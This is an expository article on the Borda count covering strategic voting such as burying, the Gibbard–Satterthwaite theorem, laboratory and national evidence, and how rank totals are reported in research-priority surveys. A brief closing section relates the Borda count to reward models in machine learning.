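People who know how the points work can sometimes get a better result by giving a false order. Recounts of old ballots don't account for this, because they treat every ranking as the voter's real opinion. Borda reportedly told critics who raised the problem that his method was only for honest people.

### Putting a rival last

Suppose three of five voters rank A, B, C and the other two rank B, A, C. If first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0, A wins by 8 to 7. The two who prefer B can make B win by ranking A last, even though they think C is worse.

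| Ballots | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sincere | 8 | 7 | 0 | A |
| The two put A last | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
| The other three also put B last | 6 | 4 | 5 | A |

Social choice theorists call this tactic *burying*. B gains no points from it, but A loses one on each of the two ballots. With m alternatives, a voter who ranks a favourite first and its main rival second can widen the favourite's lead on that ballot from one point to m − 1 by moving the rival to last place. In the nano-electrotechnology survey, if 19 respondents (4% of the total) who had ranked Fabrication tools first and Sensors second had moved Sensors to eighth, Sensors would have lost six points on each ballot, or 114 in all, more than its 109-point lead.

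Burying can backfire. In the last row of the table, C comes within a point of winning although all five voters think it the worst. With more strong candidates, the worst can win outright. Suppose six voters are split evenly between A, B and C as their favourite, and all six put D second to keep points from their favourite's rivals. If the rivals share the last two places evenly, D wins with 12 points to 8 each for A, B and C, even if all six voters think D the worst.

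Top-heavy weights make burying less effective. If first place is worth 1, second place s and last place 0, the two voters in the example succeed only when s is above ⅓. But, as the recount of American elections showed, top-heavy weights also increase the reward for *compromising*, or moving a second choice to the top. With three alternatives, compromising gives the second choice an extra 1 − s points, while burying takes s points from a rival in second place. The two amounts add up to 1, so no choice of weights reduces both.

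Voters can also change a result by leaving places blank, without stating a false order. If the two voters rank only B, then with 3, 2 and 1 points B wins by 12 to 9 under the untreated count, ties with A under averaging, and loses by 9 to 8 under the modified count. In the American recount, too, shortened ballots could help most often under the untreated count and never under the modified count.

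B's supporters could instead nominate a near-copy of B. If everyone ranked the copy just below B, B would win by one point on sincere ballots. An organiser can rule out short ballots by requiring complete rankings and stop extra nominations by fixing the list, but neither measure prevents burying.

### No reasonable ranking method is immune

The philosopher Allan Gibbard (in 1973) and the economist Mark Satterthwaite (in 1975) independently proved a theorem about insincere ranking. It covers methods that pick exactly one winner from the voters' rankings without using chance. If at least three alternatives can win and voters may submit any ranking, then either one voter dictates the result or, for some set of voters' true preferences, a voter can get a winner they prefer by ranking insincerely.

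The original proofs use Arrow's theorem. Suppose nobody can ever gain from an insincere ranking. We can then order any two alternatives x and y by moving both to the top of every ballot, keeping each voter's order of the two, and seeing which one wins. The resulting group order meets all of Arrow's conditions except possibly the ban on dictators, so there must be a dictator.

Voters can manipulate the Borda count, but they can also manipulate plurality, instant runoff and ranked pairs, so this alone is not a reason to prefer another ranking method. The theorem does not apply to majority voting between two alternatives, or to choosing the median voter's favourite when opinions fit a line from left to right. In other cases, a useful comparison has to consider how often voters have opportunities to manipulate the result, how many must act together and how much they need to know.

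The Borda count does badly against strategic voting. In *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, Green-Armytage (2013) tested eight voting methods in elections simulated three ways. The main test was how often sincere voting was stable, meaning that no group of voters could all gain by changing their ballots. The Borda count was among the four most vulnerable methods, as was approval voting, in which voters back as many candidates as they like. Instant runoff was the least vulnerable, and plurality was the most vulnerable to compromising.

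Insincere voting does not always make the outcome worse. Lehtinen (2007), in *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men*, simulated voters who maximised their expected utility and found that their total utility was higher than under sincere voting. The gain remained when only some types of voter acted strategically and when voters had unreliable information. It was largest when some types of voter felt more strongly than others.

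In the five-voter example, whether burying A raises total utility depends on how strongly the voters feel. Suppose the three A supporters value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the other two voters value B at 1 and A at 0.2. Electing B then gives a total utility of 4.7, and electing A gives only 3.4. The two B supporters have the most to lose, so they also have the most reason to bury A. But if the three felt as strongly as the two, the same tactic would lower total utility.

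### Why hard calculations offer little protection

A single voter can easily find an insincere ballot that works, if one exists. The voter puts the chosen candidate first and then ranks the others from fewest points so far to most, so the strongest rival ends up last.

Two allies face a harder problem. Each rival can receive only a certain number of points before it overtakes their candidate. Each ally must give the m − 1 rivals the points from m − 2 down to 0, and no rival's combined points from the two ballots can exceed its limit. In 2011, teams led by Nadja Betzler and Jessica Davies independently proved that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

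That result concerns the worst case as the number of candidates grows. With eight candidates, two allies who both rank the same one first can each order the other seven in 5,040 ways. That makes about 25 million combinations, which a computer can check quickly. For longer lists, Michael Zuckerman, Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein showed that filling in the ballots one at a time, by the single voter's method, needs at most one more voter than the smallest group that could succeed. Davies and colleagues developed shortcuts that found the smallest possible group in almost all the random elections they tried.

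All of these methods require knowledge of everyone else's ballots. In practice, that information is usually harder to get than the computing power.

### Laboratory elections

Researchers cannot tell from an ordinary ballot whether the voter was sincere. In a laboratory, they can pay each subject an amount that depends on who wins, then compare the subject's ranking with the payments.

Forsythe, Rietz and colleagues based the electorate in *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections* (1996) on Borda's own example. Two of their six sessions used Borda points, with 28 subjects in each. The subjects voted in groups of 14, and each group held eight elections in a row. In each group, four voters earned most if Orange won, four if Green won and six if Blue won. The eight Orange and Green supporters earned least if Blue won, so Blue was the Condorcet loser. Everyone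 knew these payments and the number of voters of each type.

If everyone votes sincerely, Blue gets 12 of the 42 points and cannot win. But if Blue looks harmless, an Orange supporter may give Blue the middle point to keep it from Green, and a Green supporter may do the same to Orange. Three such ballots among the eight can be enough to elect Blue. The eight "majority" voters cast these ballots:

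| Ballot | Without polls | With a poll before each election |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 71.9% | 75.8% |
| Favourite first, second choice last | 19.3% | 13.5% |
| Second choice first, favourite second | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Any other, including blank | 2.3% | 2.9% |

Under the Borda count, Blue, the Condorcet loser, won 9.7% of the elections without polls and 11.1% of those with them, counting ties as fractions of a win. Insincere ballots therefore removed the Borda count's guarantee against electing a Condorcet loser. Plurality still did worse on the same payments, electing Blue 26.0% of the time without polls and 19.8% with them, although the evidence that it did worse than the other methods was only borderline significant.

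Subjects buried their second choice more often when Blue had trailed in the previous poll or election. Blue's supporters seem to have expected this. They abstained from more than two thirds of the polls, apparently to make Blue look weak. The other voters largely ignored the poll results. Only 18 of the 42 clear poll leaders went on to win or tie.

Kube and Puppe (2009), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, gave one voter an advantage over the rest. Their 144 subjects voted in committees of three on four options, with 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. One member preferred a, b, c, d and knew the others' preferences, which were b, a, c, d and c, b, a, d. The other two knew only their own. These are the totals for three ballots the informed member could cast if the others were sincere:

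| Informed member's ballot | a | b | c | d | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d (sincere) | 9 | 10 | 8 | 3 | b |
| a, d, c, b (burying b) | 9 | 8 | 8 | 5 | a |
| b, a, c, d (supporting b) | 8 | 11 | 8 | 3 | b |

Overall, 31% of the informed members' ballots were sincere, compared with 75% of the others' first-round ballots, excluding ballots that subjects said they had filled in at random. Yet few informed members tried to get *a* elected. When they knew the others' preferences but not their votes, between 11% and 17% cast a ballot that would have elected *a* if the others had voted sincerely. When they also saw the votes, they took about half of the opportunities to get a better winner.

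The second row of the table helps explain the difference. If the informed member buries b, option a leads by only one point, and one unexpected ballot could elect c, which pays that member much less than b. Nearly half the informed members who had not seen the votes ranked b, their second choice, first. Most who explained this said they wanted to avoid a bad result. Their insincere ballots strengthened b, which would have won anyway.

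Some misreporting seems to have no strategic purpose. In a follow-up with 96 new subjects, about a quarter ranked insincerely even though they didn't know anyone else's preferences and so had no obvious way to gain. Kube and Puppe suggest that people who take part in an experiment want to do more than copy down their preferences. If 25% of subjects rank insincerely in another experiment, many of them may therefore not be trying to manipulate the result.

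They also treat the success rate of about one half as an upper limit for ordinary elections, which are more complex. That is doubtful, because a successful manipulation earned the subject an extra €1.50, nobody learned the results until the end, and the informed member had no allies. A politician or grant applicant may have much more to gain and more time to learn.

Bassi (2015), in *Voting systems and strategic manipulation*, compared the Borda count with plurality and approval voting. Under plurality, people were most likely to vote sincerely and most likely to cast the vote that served them best given what the others were likely to do. They were least likely to do either under the Borda count. As in the three-person committees, they often departed from their true order without finding the ballot that would have helped them most.

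*Voting for Compromises* (Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier, 2022) reports experiments with much larger groups. The 5,820 subjects voted in electorates of 6, 30 or 1,200, and everyone knew how much each option paid each type of voter. A large share of ballots were insincere under the Borda count, similar to the share under plurality. But the test for sincerity was stricter under Borda, because with five options a sincere ballot had to match one order out of 120.

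In two elections with 1,200 voters each, the options were an equal payment for everyone, a payment with the highest total, and three that each favoured a third of the voters. If voters had ranked the options purely by their own payment, the equal option would have beaten its nearest rival by 400 points in both elections. Some voters ranked them differently, and it won by 194 and 148 points instead.

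Results were more mixed in small electorates. The option that sincere voting predicted won 96.7% of the Borda elections in one setting with six voters, but only 64.8% and 72.8% in two settings that had a second compromise option. Some subjects may have ranked the equal option higher because they thought it fair. To allow for this, Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier also asked subjects to rank the options as if one randomly chosen person would decide alone. Judged by these rankings, votes were generally sincere about as often as before.

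In a laboratory experiment, Mata Pérez and Laruelle (*Preference Intensity in Positional Voting*) varied the score for second place and the prize voters received if their second choice won. Manipulation fell as either one rose. A higher score for second place reduces the gain from compromising but increases the gain from burying, so it could increase manipulation where voters are mainly tempted to bury.

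### Kiribati, Nauru and Slovenia

Three countries have used rank points in national politics, where far more was at stake. Reilly (2002), in *Social Choice in the South Seas*, drew attention to the two Pacific cases, which electoral scholars had overlooked. He warns that under the Borda count, voters may learn to leave names off their ballots or to rank their favourite's closest rival last.

In Kiribati, members of parliament used Borda points to nominate candidates for president, and the public then chose among the nominees. Each member ranked four names, however many were standing. The voters were a few dozen politicians who knew one another and cared a great deal about the result, which favoured tactical ranking. Tactical ranking was already an important part of the process by 1991, when parliament nominated the candidates to succeed Ieremia Tabai, the country's first president.

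A large bloc could shut out a popular rival if its members ranked only their own four candidates and rotated the order, so that each averaged 2.5 points per ballot. If all the other members put the rival first, for 4 points each, the rival misses the top four whenever the bloc has more than 8/13 of the members, or about 62%. But readers can't tell from a list of nominees whether a bloc did this, because a popular politician may also miss out when colleagues sincerely prefer others. Telling the two apart would require the ballots and some independent evidence of members' opinions. A change in the law ended the method in October 2002, although Fox and Bruyns describe it as still in use.

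Nauru has elected its parliament with harmonic weights since 1971. The country's secretary for justice, an Irishman named Desmond Dowdall, devised the system. These weights change which voting tactics work best. With ten candidates, moving a rival from second to last lowers the rival's score by 44% of the gap between first and last place, compared with 89% under equal steps. Moving a second choice to first raises that candidate's score by 56% of the gap, compared with 11%. Nauruans therefore have less reason to move a rival to last place and more reason to give first place to someone with a real chance.

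Nauruan politics still involves tactics under this method. Roland Kun, a former member of parliament, has said that factions nominate "buffer candidates" who have little hope of winning. A faction's supporters can rank these candidates just below their favourite, which pushes stronger rivals down. Nauru still used Dowdall's weights at its general election in September 2025.

Slovenia uses the Borda count for the two seats reserved for its Italian and Hungarian minorities. Each community tends to have two or three rival groups, and the rule was meant to favour candidates acceptable to all of them. Only about 42% of voters have ranked a second candidate. Some of the rest may have wanted to deny points to their favourite's rivals, but others may have had no opinion about them. A sentence in the electoral law also limits voters to one candidate, though lawyers disagree about whether it applies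 to these seats. In 2008, unranked candidates got one point each instead of none.

Published results could give only indirect evidence of burying in any of these countries. If burying were common, more voters than expected would rank leading candidates last and obscure ones in the middle. But sincere voters can do the same if the electorate is divided over the leading candidates and knows little about the obscure ones.

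### When insincere ranking matters less

Laboratory experiments measure individual behaviour better than field cases do, because researchers know what each subject stands to gain. They are weaker evidence on organised manipulation, because the subjects were mostly strangers with no party or employer in common, and only small sums were at stake. The field cases suggest that politicians do organise, through coordinated rankings and extra nominations, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how often. A low rate of successful manipulation in the laboratory therefore suggests that it would also be rare in a survey of unconnected individuals, but is much weaker evidence about a parliament.

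Insincere rankings have less effect in a large group if people act alone. With m alternatives, a voter who prefers one alternative to another can shift the point difference between them by at most m − 2 by ranking insincerely. That is six points with eight alternatives, which would hardly affect the 109-point lead in the nano-electrotechnology survey. In a committee of three, one ballot can decide the result. A large group is less protected if an employer or trade association can tell people how to rank, since 19 coordinated ballots might have been enough to overturn the lead in that survey.

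Lack of information also protects against tactical ranking. Respondents who do not know which items are close to the top cannot tell which rival to rank last, and a wrong guess may help something they like even less. Organisers can preserve this uncertainty by keeping running totals private. Hiding the weights does less, because a respondent who knows the main rival can still put it last, and doing so never narrows the favourite's lead over that rival, whatever permitted weights are used.

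The third condition is that respondents have little to gain from the result. Engineers asked for a general view of their field may have no reason to misreport. Applicants have a reason to misreport when they rank proposals competing with theirs for the same money, as do companies ranking standards that would help or hurt their products.

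## Rank totals in priority surveys and other published work

Organisers of priority surveys often invite people because they have a stake in the answer. *Priority European strategies for sustainable access to high-quality genetic counselling in cancer* (McCrary, Van Valckenborgh and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi survey, in which a panel answers in several rounds and sees a summary of earlier answers. Specialists and patient representatives across the European Union were asked how to make genetic counselling easier to get. Genetic counsellors were one of the four main groups on the panel, and the top-ranked strategy was EU-wide recognition of genetic counsellors.

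### Three choices from a shortlist

In the second round, 66 participants named their first, second and third priorities from 19 strategies, for 3, 2 and 1 points. Five strategies each had at least 15 mentions and 32 points. None of the other 14 had more than 8 mentions or 15 points, so points and plain mentions pick the same five. In the third round, 68 participants chose three of the five:

| Strategy | Points |
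|---|---|
| EU-wide recognition of genetic counsellors | 119 |
| Genetics expertise in writing cancer guidelines | 88 |
| EU registration and education for genetic counsellors | 69 |
| Full reimbursement for counselling that follows guidelines | 64 |
| Genetics training for cancer doctors | 62 |

The totals add up to 402 points, but complete ballots would have produced 408, so at least one ballot had blanks. McCrary and colleagues found that recognition scored significantly higher than the bottom three strategies. Its 31-point lead over guideline expertise was not significant, and neither was any difference among the four strategies below recognition. The study's Friedman statistic of 18.6 corresponds to a Kendall's W of about 0.07, so the panel's agreement was weak.

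Sixteen of the 68 voters were genetic counsellors, and they ranked recognition higher than every other group did. If all 16 put it first, they supplied 48 of its 119 points and the other 52 voters supplied 71. In that case, guideline expertise would have led among those 52 if the counsellors gave it fewer than 17 of its 88 points. The overall totals don't show whether this happened, but separate totals for each group would. This matters in practice because, as McCrary and colleagues note, geneticists' support has been decisive where other countries have tried to recognise counsellors. The geneticists on the panel gave recognition an average urgency of 6.9 out of 9, just under the study's threshold of 7.

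### Support and priority measured separately

*Multi-sector stakeholder consensus on tackling the complex health and social needs* (Hwang, Hampton and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 44 people in Australia who work with or study older people leaving prison. Respondents rated the importance of 37 recommendations from 1 to 9, then listed their top seven priorities in order. The first priority received 7 points, the second 6, and so on down to 1.

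The ratings barely separate the recommendations, since 16 have a median of 9 and another 18 have a median of 8. Hwang and colleagues order items with equal medians by how closely the raters agreed. The priority scores vary much more, from 145 for an independent team to coordinate release planning down to zero for two recommendations. One, filling gaps in services for older women leaving prison, has a median importance of 9, the highest possible rating. The other, more involvement from religious groups, has a median of 6, the lowest on the list. Nobody put either in their top seven, so the points cannot distinguish between them.

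Cutting the list by priority score alone would therefore drop the proposal on women along with the one on religious groups. Hwang and colleagues warn against reading the priority order as an order of importance, and interpret it as a mixture of urgency and likely support from several sectors.

They also print each group's scores, so readers can check the table. The four groups' scores for the coordinating team add up to 125, but the printed total is 145. The table shows 27 points from Corrective Services staff but lists the team as their first priority, ahead of items with 35 and 32, so the 27 is probably a misprint for 47. For eight other recommendations, the sum of the group scores differs from the printed total by up to six points. These differences affect the order. The recommendations in fourth and fifth place have printed totals of 79 and 76, but their group scores both add up to 82.

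The group scores also show where support came from. Life skills courses ranked eighth overall with 67 points, all from prison health and Corrective Services staff, who made up 29 of the 44 respondents. The researchers and the mixed group of support workers, advocates and others gave the courses no points.

### One result in two columns

Ivory, Ditzel and Meabon (2026), in *Stakeholder-informed priorities for process improvement in Warfighter Brain Health efforts*, surveyed 64 people connected to US special operations forces about blast exposure and mild brain injury. For each ranking question they report a "Borda-style" score, the mean rank and the number of first places. These are the top three of 12 symptom areas:

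| Symptom area | Score | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, concentration and decision-making | 83.9 | 2.94 |
| Depressed mood and isolation | 83.3 | 3.00 |
| Suicidal thoughts and behaviours | 75.8 | 3.91 |

The score equals 100 × (m + 1 − mean rank)/m, so the score and mean rank columns contain the same information, and one cannot be used to confirm the other. The first-place counts do add information. Suicidal thoughts received 29 first places, the most of any area, and would win under plurality. Ivory and colleagues suggest that some respondents see suicide as the most urgent problem, while a broader share put cognition and mood near the top. An organisation planning crisis support has good reason to pay more attention to the 29 first places than to the overall score.

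Ivory and colleagues did not have the individual responses, so they reconstructed the rank counts by measuring the heights of bars in charts, then adjusted each item's counts to add up to the number of respondents. The top two areas are only four points apart on an ordinary Borda count, so they would tie if the reconstruction put a single response for depressed mood in fifth place when it belonged in first. The gap between these two areas and suicidal thoughts is nearly a whole rank, which makes it much less sensitive to such errors.

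The 64 respondents ranked five possible audiences for new information, but the first places add up to 31 + 20 + 17 + 16 + 3 = 87. Misread bars are unlikely to account for 23 extra first places, so the survey probably let people give the same rank to several audiences. The mean ranks fit this explanation, since they add up to 13.4 rather than the 15 that strict rankings of five items would give. If ties were allowed, the totals are no longer counts of head-to-head votes, and the results for the Borda count do not automatically apply.

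The same duplication occurs in *Heard, not judged*, a much smaller study in which Ayub, Imran and colleagues (2026) asked ten adolescents in Lahore who had harmed themselves to rank five aspects of care. The paper describes the Borda count as complementary to the mean rank, but with 4 points for first place and 0 for last, each total is exactly 10 × (5 − mean rank). Feeling heard, for example, has a mean rank of 2.60 and therefore 24 points. Other summaries give different orders, with clear communication third on points, second by number of first-place rankings and fourth by median rank.

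Ayub and colleagues conclude that the adolescents consistently put relationships ahead of procedures, but the rankings do not show that consistency. Friedman's statistic for the five mean ranks is 1.84, whereas random rankings would give 4 on average. The study's interviews with four of the adolescents are better evidence for its conclusion.

### Ratings that are not rankings

Fellenor, Britten and colleagues (2021) collected 92 research questions about the use of medicines for *A multi-stakeholder approach to the co-production of the research agenda*. At a workshop, 32 people rated each question on a seven-point scale, from 7 points for "extremely important" to 1 for "extremely unimportant". In the paper's worked example of what it calls a Borda count, 19 people give the top rating, eight the next and five the one below, for a total of (19 × 7) + (8 × 6) + (5 × 5) = 206.

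When a survey adds up ratings, a participant can give every question 7 points, whereas someone who ranks has to put one question below another. Adding up ratings can also overrule a majority when there are only two options, which a Borda count never does. If three of five people rate Y at 7 and X at 6, and the other two rate X at 7 and Y at 1, X wins by 32 to 23.

Ratings share the advantages of the grades used in majority judgment, but calling them Borda scores may lead readers to assume that the theorems about the Borda count apply. *Delphi approach to prioritising research in cardiovascular and kidney disease* avoids this by reporting similar ratings as mean scores.

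Fellenor and colleagues add that they ranked the weighted totals "according to median score", which leaves the ordering rule unclear. Fourteen of the 28 questions on polypharmacy (taking several medicines at once) were each rated important or extremely important by more than half the participants, so each must have a median of 6, 6.5 or 7. The top five questions have five different ranks but only three possible medians, so something other than the median rating must have separated some of them.

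### Tied choices and unlisted items

Dorris, Grealis and colleagues (2022), in *Priorities for rheumatic and musculoskeletal disease research in Ireland*, asked people to rank their top ten of 38 research topics. A first choice received 10 points, a second choice 9, and so on down to 1. One version of the online form let respondents give several topics the same rank. If someone ranked three topics first, Dorris and colleagues gave each 8 points and the next topic 7.

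The three topics occupy the places worth 10, 9 and 8 points, so averaging would give them 9 each. Under the study's rule, the ballot distributes 52 points instead of the usual 55. By the same rule, ten tied first choices would get 1 point each, compared with 5.5 under averaging. Dorris and colleagues wanted to stop any respondent from giving out more than 55 points, and averaging would have done that without penalising ties.

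A few such ballots could affect the order of the topics in sixth to ninth place, which have 866, 866, 865 and 864 points. These topics are the biology of rheumatic diseases, diet, diagnosis and mental health. The published table numbers them 6, 7, 8 and 9, even though the first two are tied. These totals give a funder no basis for preferring one of the four. The top three topics are more clearly separated from the rest, since third place has 1,199 points and fourth has 945.

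Short lists involve a less visible choice. Giving zero to every unlisted item treats a respondent's eleventh favourite of 38 topics the same as their least favourite. It also determines how much a first choice is worth compared with the last place on the list. Averaging the points for the unlisted places, as in the averaged Borda count, gives a very different ratio:

| Ballot | Points used | Averaged points above an unlisted item | First choice equals this many last-listed choices: used | Averaged |
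|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic counselling, 3 of 19 | 3 to 1 | 10.5 to 8.5 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Genetic counselling, 3 of 5 | 3 to 1 | 3.5 to 1.5 | 3 | 2.3 |
| Leaving prison, 7 of 37 | 7 to 1 | 21.5 to 15.5 | 7 | 1.4 |
| Rheumatic disease, 10 of 38 | 10 to 1 | 23.5 to 14.5 | 10 | 1.6 |

With m items and t places, averaging puts the last listed item (m − t + 1)/2 points above an unlisted one. When the list of items is long, this comes close to counting how many people listed each item. The usual scale gives much more weight to the order within each person's list. An item that many people put near the bottom of their top ten therefore does far better under averaging. Neither scale is correct for every purpose, but a report can show whether the choice of scale affects its conclusions by printing the number of mentions beside the points.

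### Ranking within each stakeholder group

When one group supplies most of the respondents, adding everyone's points lets that group dominate. The James Lind Alliance (2021), a British initiative that brings patients, carers and clinicians together to choose research questions, sets out a remedy in its *Guidebook*. People choose ten questions from a long list, and in some surveys they also rank the ten. Organisers total the points separately for each group and rank the questions by those totals. They then discard the totals, give each question new points for its rank in each group, and add the new points across groups. This second stage is a Borda count in which each group casts one ballot. With 38 questions, a group's top question earns 38 points and its last earns 1.

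The method is meant to give every group equal influence, however many of its members respond. Healy, Galvin and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying trial recruitment uncertainties using a James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnership*, give the same reason for using it on 31 questions about recruiting people to clinical trials. Brunsdon, Biesty and colleagues (2019), in *What are the most important unanswered research questions in trial retention?*, applied it to 27 questions and four groups, giving tied questions joint places. More recently, *What Matters Most*, a survey on childhood cancer research in Australia, ranked questions by votes within groups of patients, caregivers and health professionals.

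Ranking within groups discards the size of each lead. Suppose three groups produce these totals:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 101 | 100 | 20 |
| Group 2 | 101 | 100 | 20 |
| Group 3 | 60 | 141 | 20 |
| Sum of scores | 262 | 341 | 60 |
| Sum of group rank points | 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 | 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |

B leads by 79 points on the summed scores, but A wins on group ranks because it leads by one point in two groups, while B leads by 81 in the third. Each group gave out 221 points, so the summed scores already weighted the groups equally without re-ranking. Someone who thinks each group should have one vote may still prefer A, since two of the three groups put it first, but one respondent in each of those two groups could have reversed the order of A and B.

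Organisers can also equalise groups without losing the margins by dividing each group's totals by its number of respondents before adding them. *Dementia in-patient units in psychiatric hospitals* describes a version of this, in which the organisers scaled up the scores from 13 people with dementia and carers to match those from 47 health professionals. Equal weight requires a factor of about 3.6, so each person in the smaller group has about 3.6 times as much effect on the result as each person in the larger one. Some such difference is unavoidable when groups of unequal size get equal weight. A group whose members agree also still has more influence than a divided one, because its members' points do not cancel out.

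Averaging the total scores of different-sized groups does not give the groups equal weight. In *Research priorities for oral health in people with severe mental ill-health*, Joury, Heidari and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,377 responses, 1,624 of them from professionals and decision-makers. They write that they gave the three groups equal weight by adding up the scores within each group and averaging the three sums. But that average is the grand total divided by three, so it puts the questions in the same order as pooling all the ballots. If they calculated the scores as described, professionals and decision-makers kept 68% of the weight. Dividing each sum by the size of its group before averaging would have given the groups equal weight.

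The Alliance's own process usually uses these totals only to shortlist about 25 questions. A workshop of patients, carers and clinicians then agrees the final top ten. Brunsdon and colleagues took 21 of their 27 questions to the workshop, so the totals eliminated only six. However, a question left off the shortlist is not normally considered again, and the *Guidebook* warns that combined scores have sometimes excluded questions that mattered greatly to one group.

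The organisers of a partnership on type 2 diabetes avoided this by not combining the lists. More than 1,500 people had ranked questions from a list of 114, and patients' and clinicians' rankings differed markedly. The organisers took every question in either group's top ten, 23 in total, and added one from the top ten of Black, Asian and minority ethnic respondents. This keeps each group's strongest concerns and lets workshop participants weigh them against one another. The *Guidebook* also advises against importance ratings at this stage, because they tend to produce very small differences between questions.

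### Benchmarks and reward models

In machine learning, benchmarks can serve as voters, since each one ranks the language models tested on it. *Metritocracy* (Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues, 2025) cites proposals to combine these rankings by the Borda count or other scoring rules, and shows how to choose a smaller set of benchmarks that gives nearly the same average points under any scoring rule. The Borda count can also arise without anyone choosing it. Developers often collect people's choices between pairs of answers and fit a *reward model*, which scores each answer so that the difference between two scores predicts how often people prefer one to the other. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that when the data pool people with different preferences, the model orders answers by Borda count. This happens because fitting matches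 each answer's predicted wins to its actual wins, and a higher score always means more predicted wins. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the exact result requires unlimited comparisons and a model flexible enough to give any answer any score, whereas in practice the data are sparse and the model is more restricted. The order also depends on which alternatives people compare. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) notes that a reward model can fail to put a Condorcet winner first, despite the method's practical success. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that the method does respect majorities and Condorcet winners if a single person judges each pair.

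### What a report should print

The full rank counts, including how many respondents left each item out, are the most useful addition to a published list of totals. With them, readers can try other weights, apply the cumulative-count test, and catch errors such as the 87 first places from 64 respondents. The Irish survey would need a table of 38 rows and 11 columns, which would fit easily in a supplement.

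The report also has to state how many points each place earns, how ties and unlisted items are scored, and how many ballots were incomplete. Organisers can prevent some arguments by fixing the cut-off rule before they see the results. In *Modernizing Brain Injury Services in British Columbia*, the team agreed beforehand to keep the ten highest-scoring priorities and anything tied with them. Two items tied for tenth place, so the team kept 11.

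If organisers combine rankings from several groups, readers need each group's size and its rank counts before any re-ranking or scaling. They can then see whether a large group or tiny leads within groups decided the order.

Readers also need a table of head-to-head results to look for a Condorcet winner or apply the sign test. Five strategies make only ten pairs, and even 19 make only 171.

A file of anonymous ballots would allow all these checks, and Ivory and colleagues would not have had to measure bars. But in small surveys, a ballot labelled with its author's profession may reveal who cast it. Organisers can remove the group labels from the file and publish separate rank counts only for groups large enough to keep their members anonymous.
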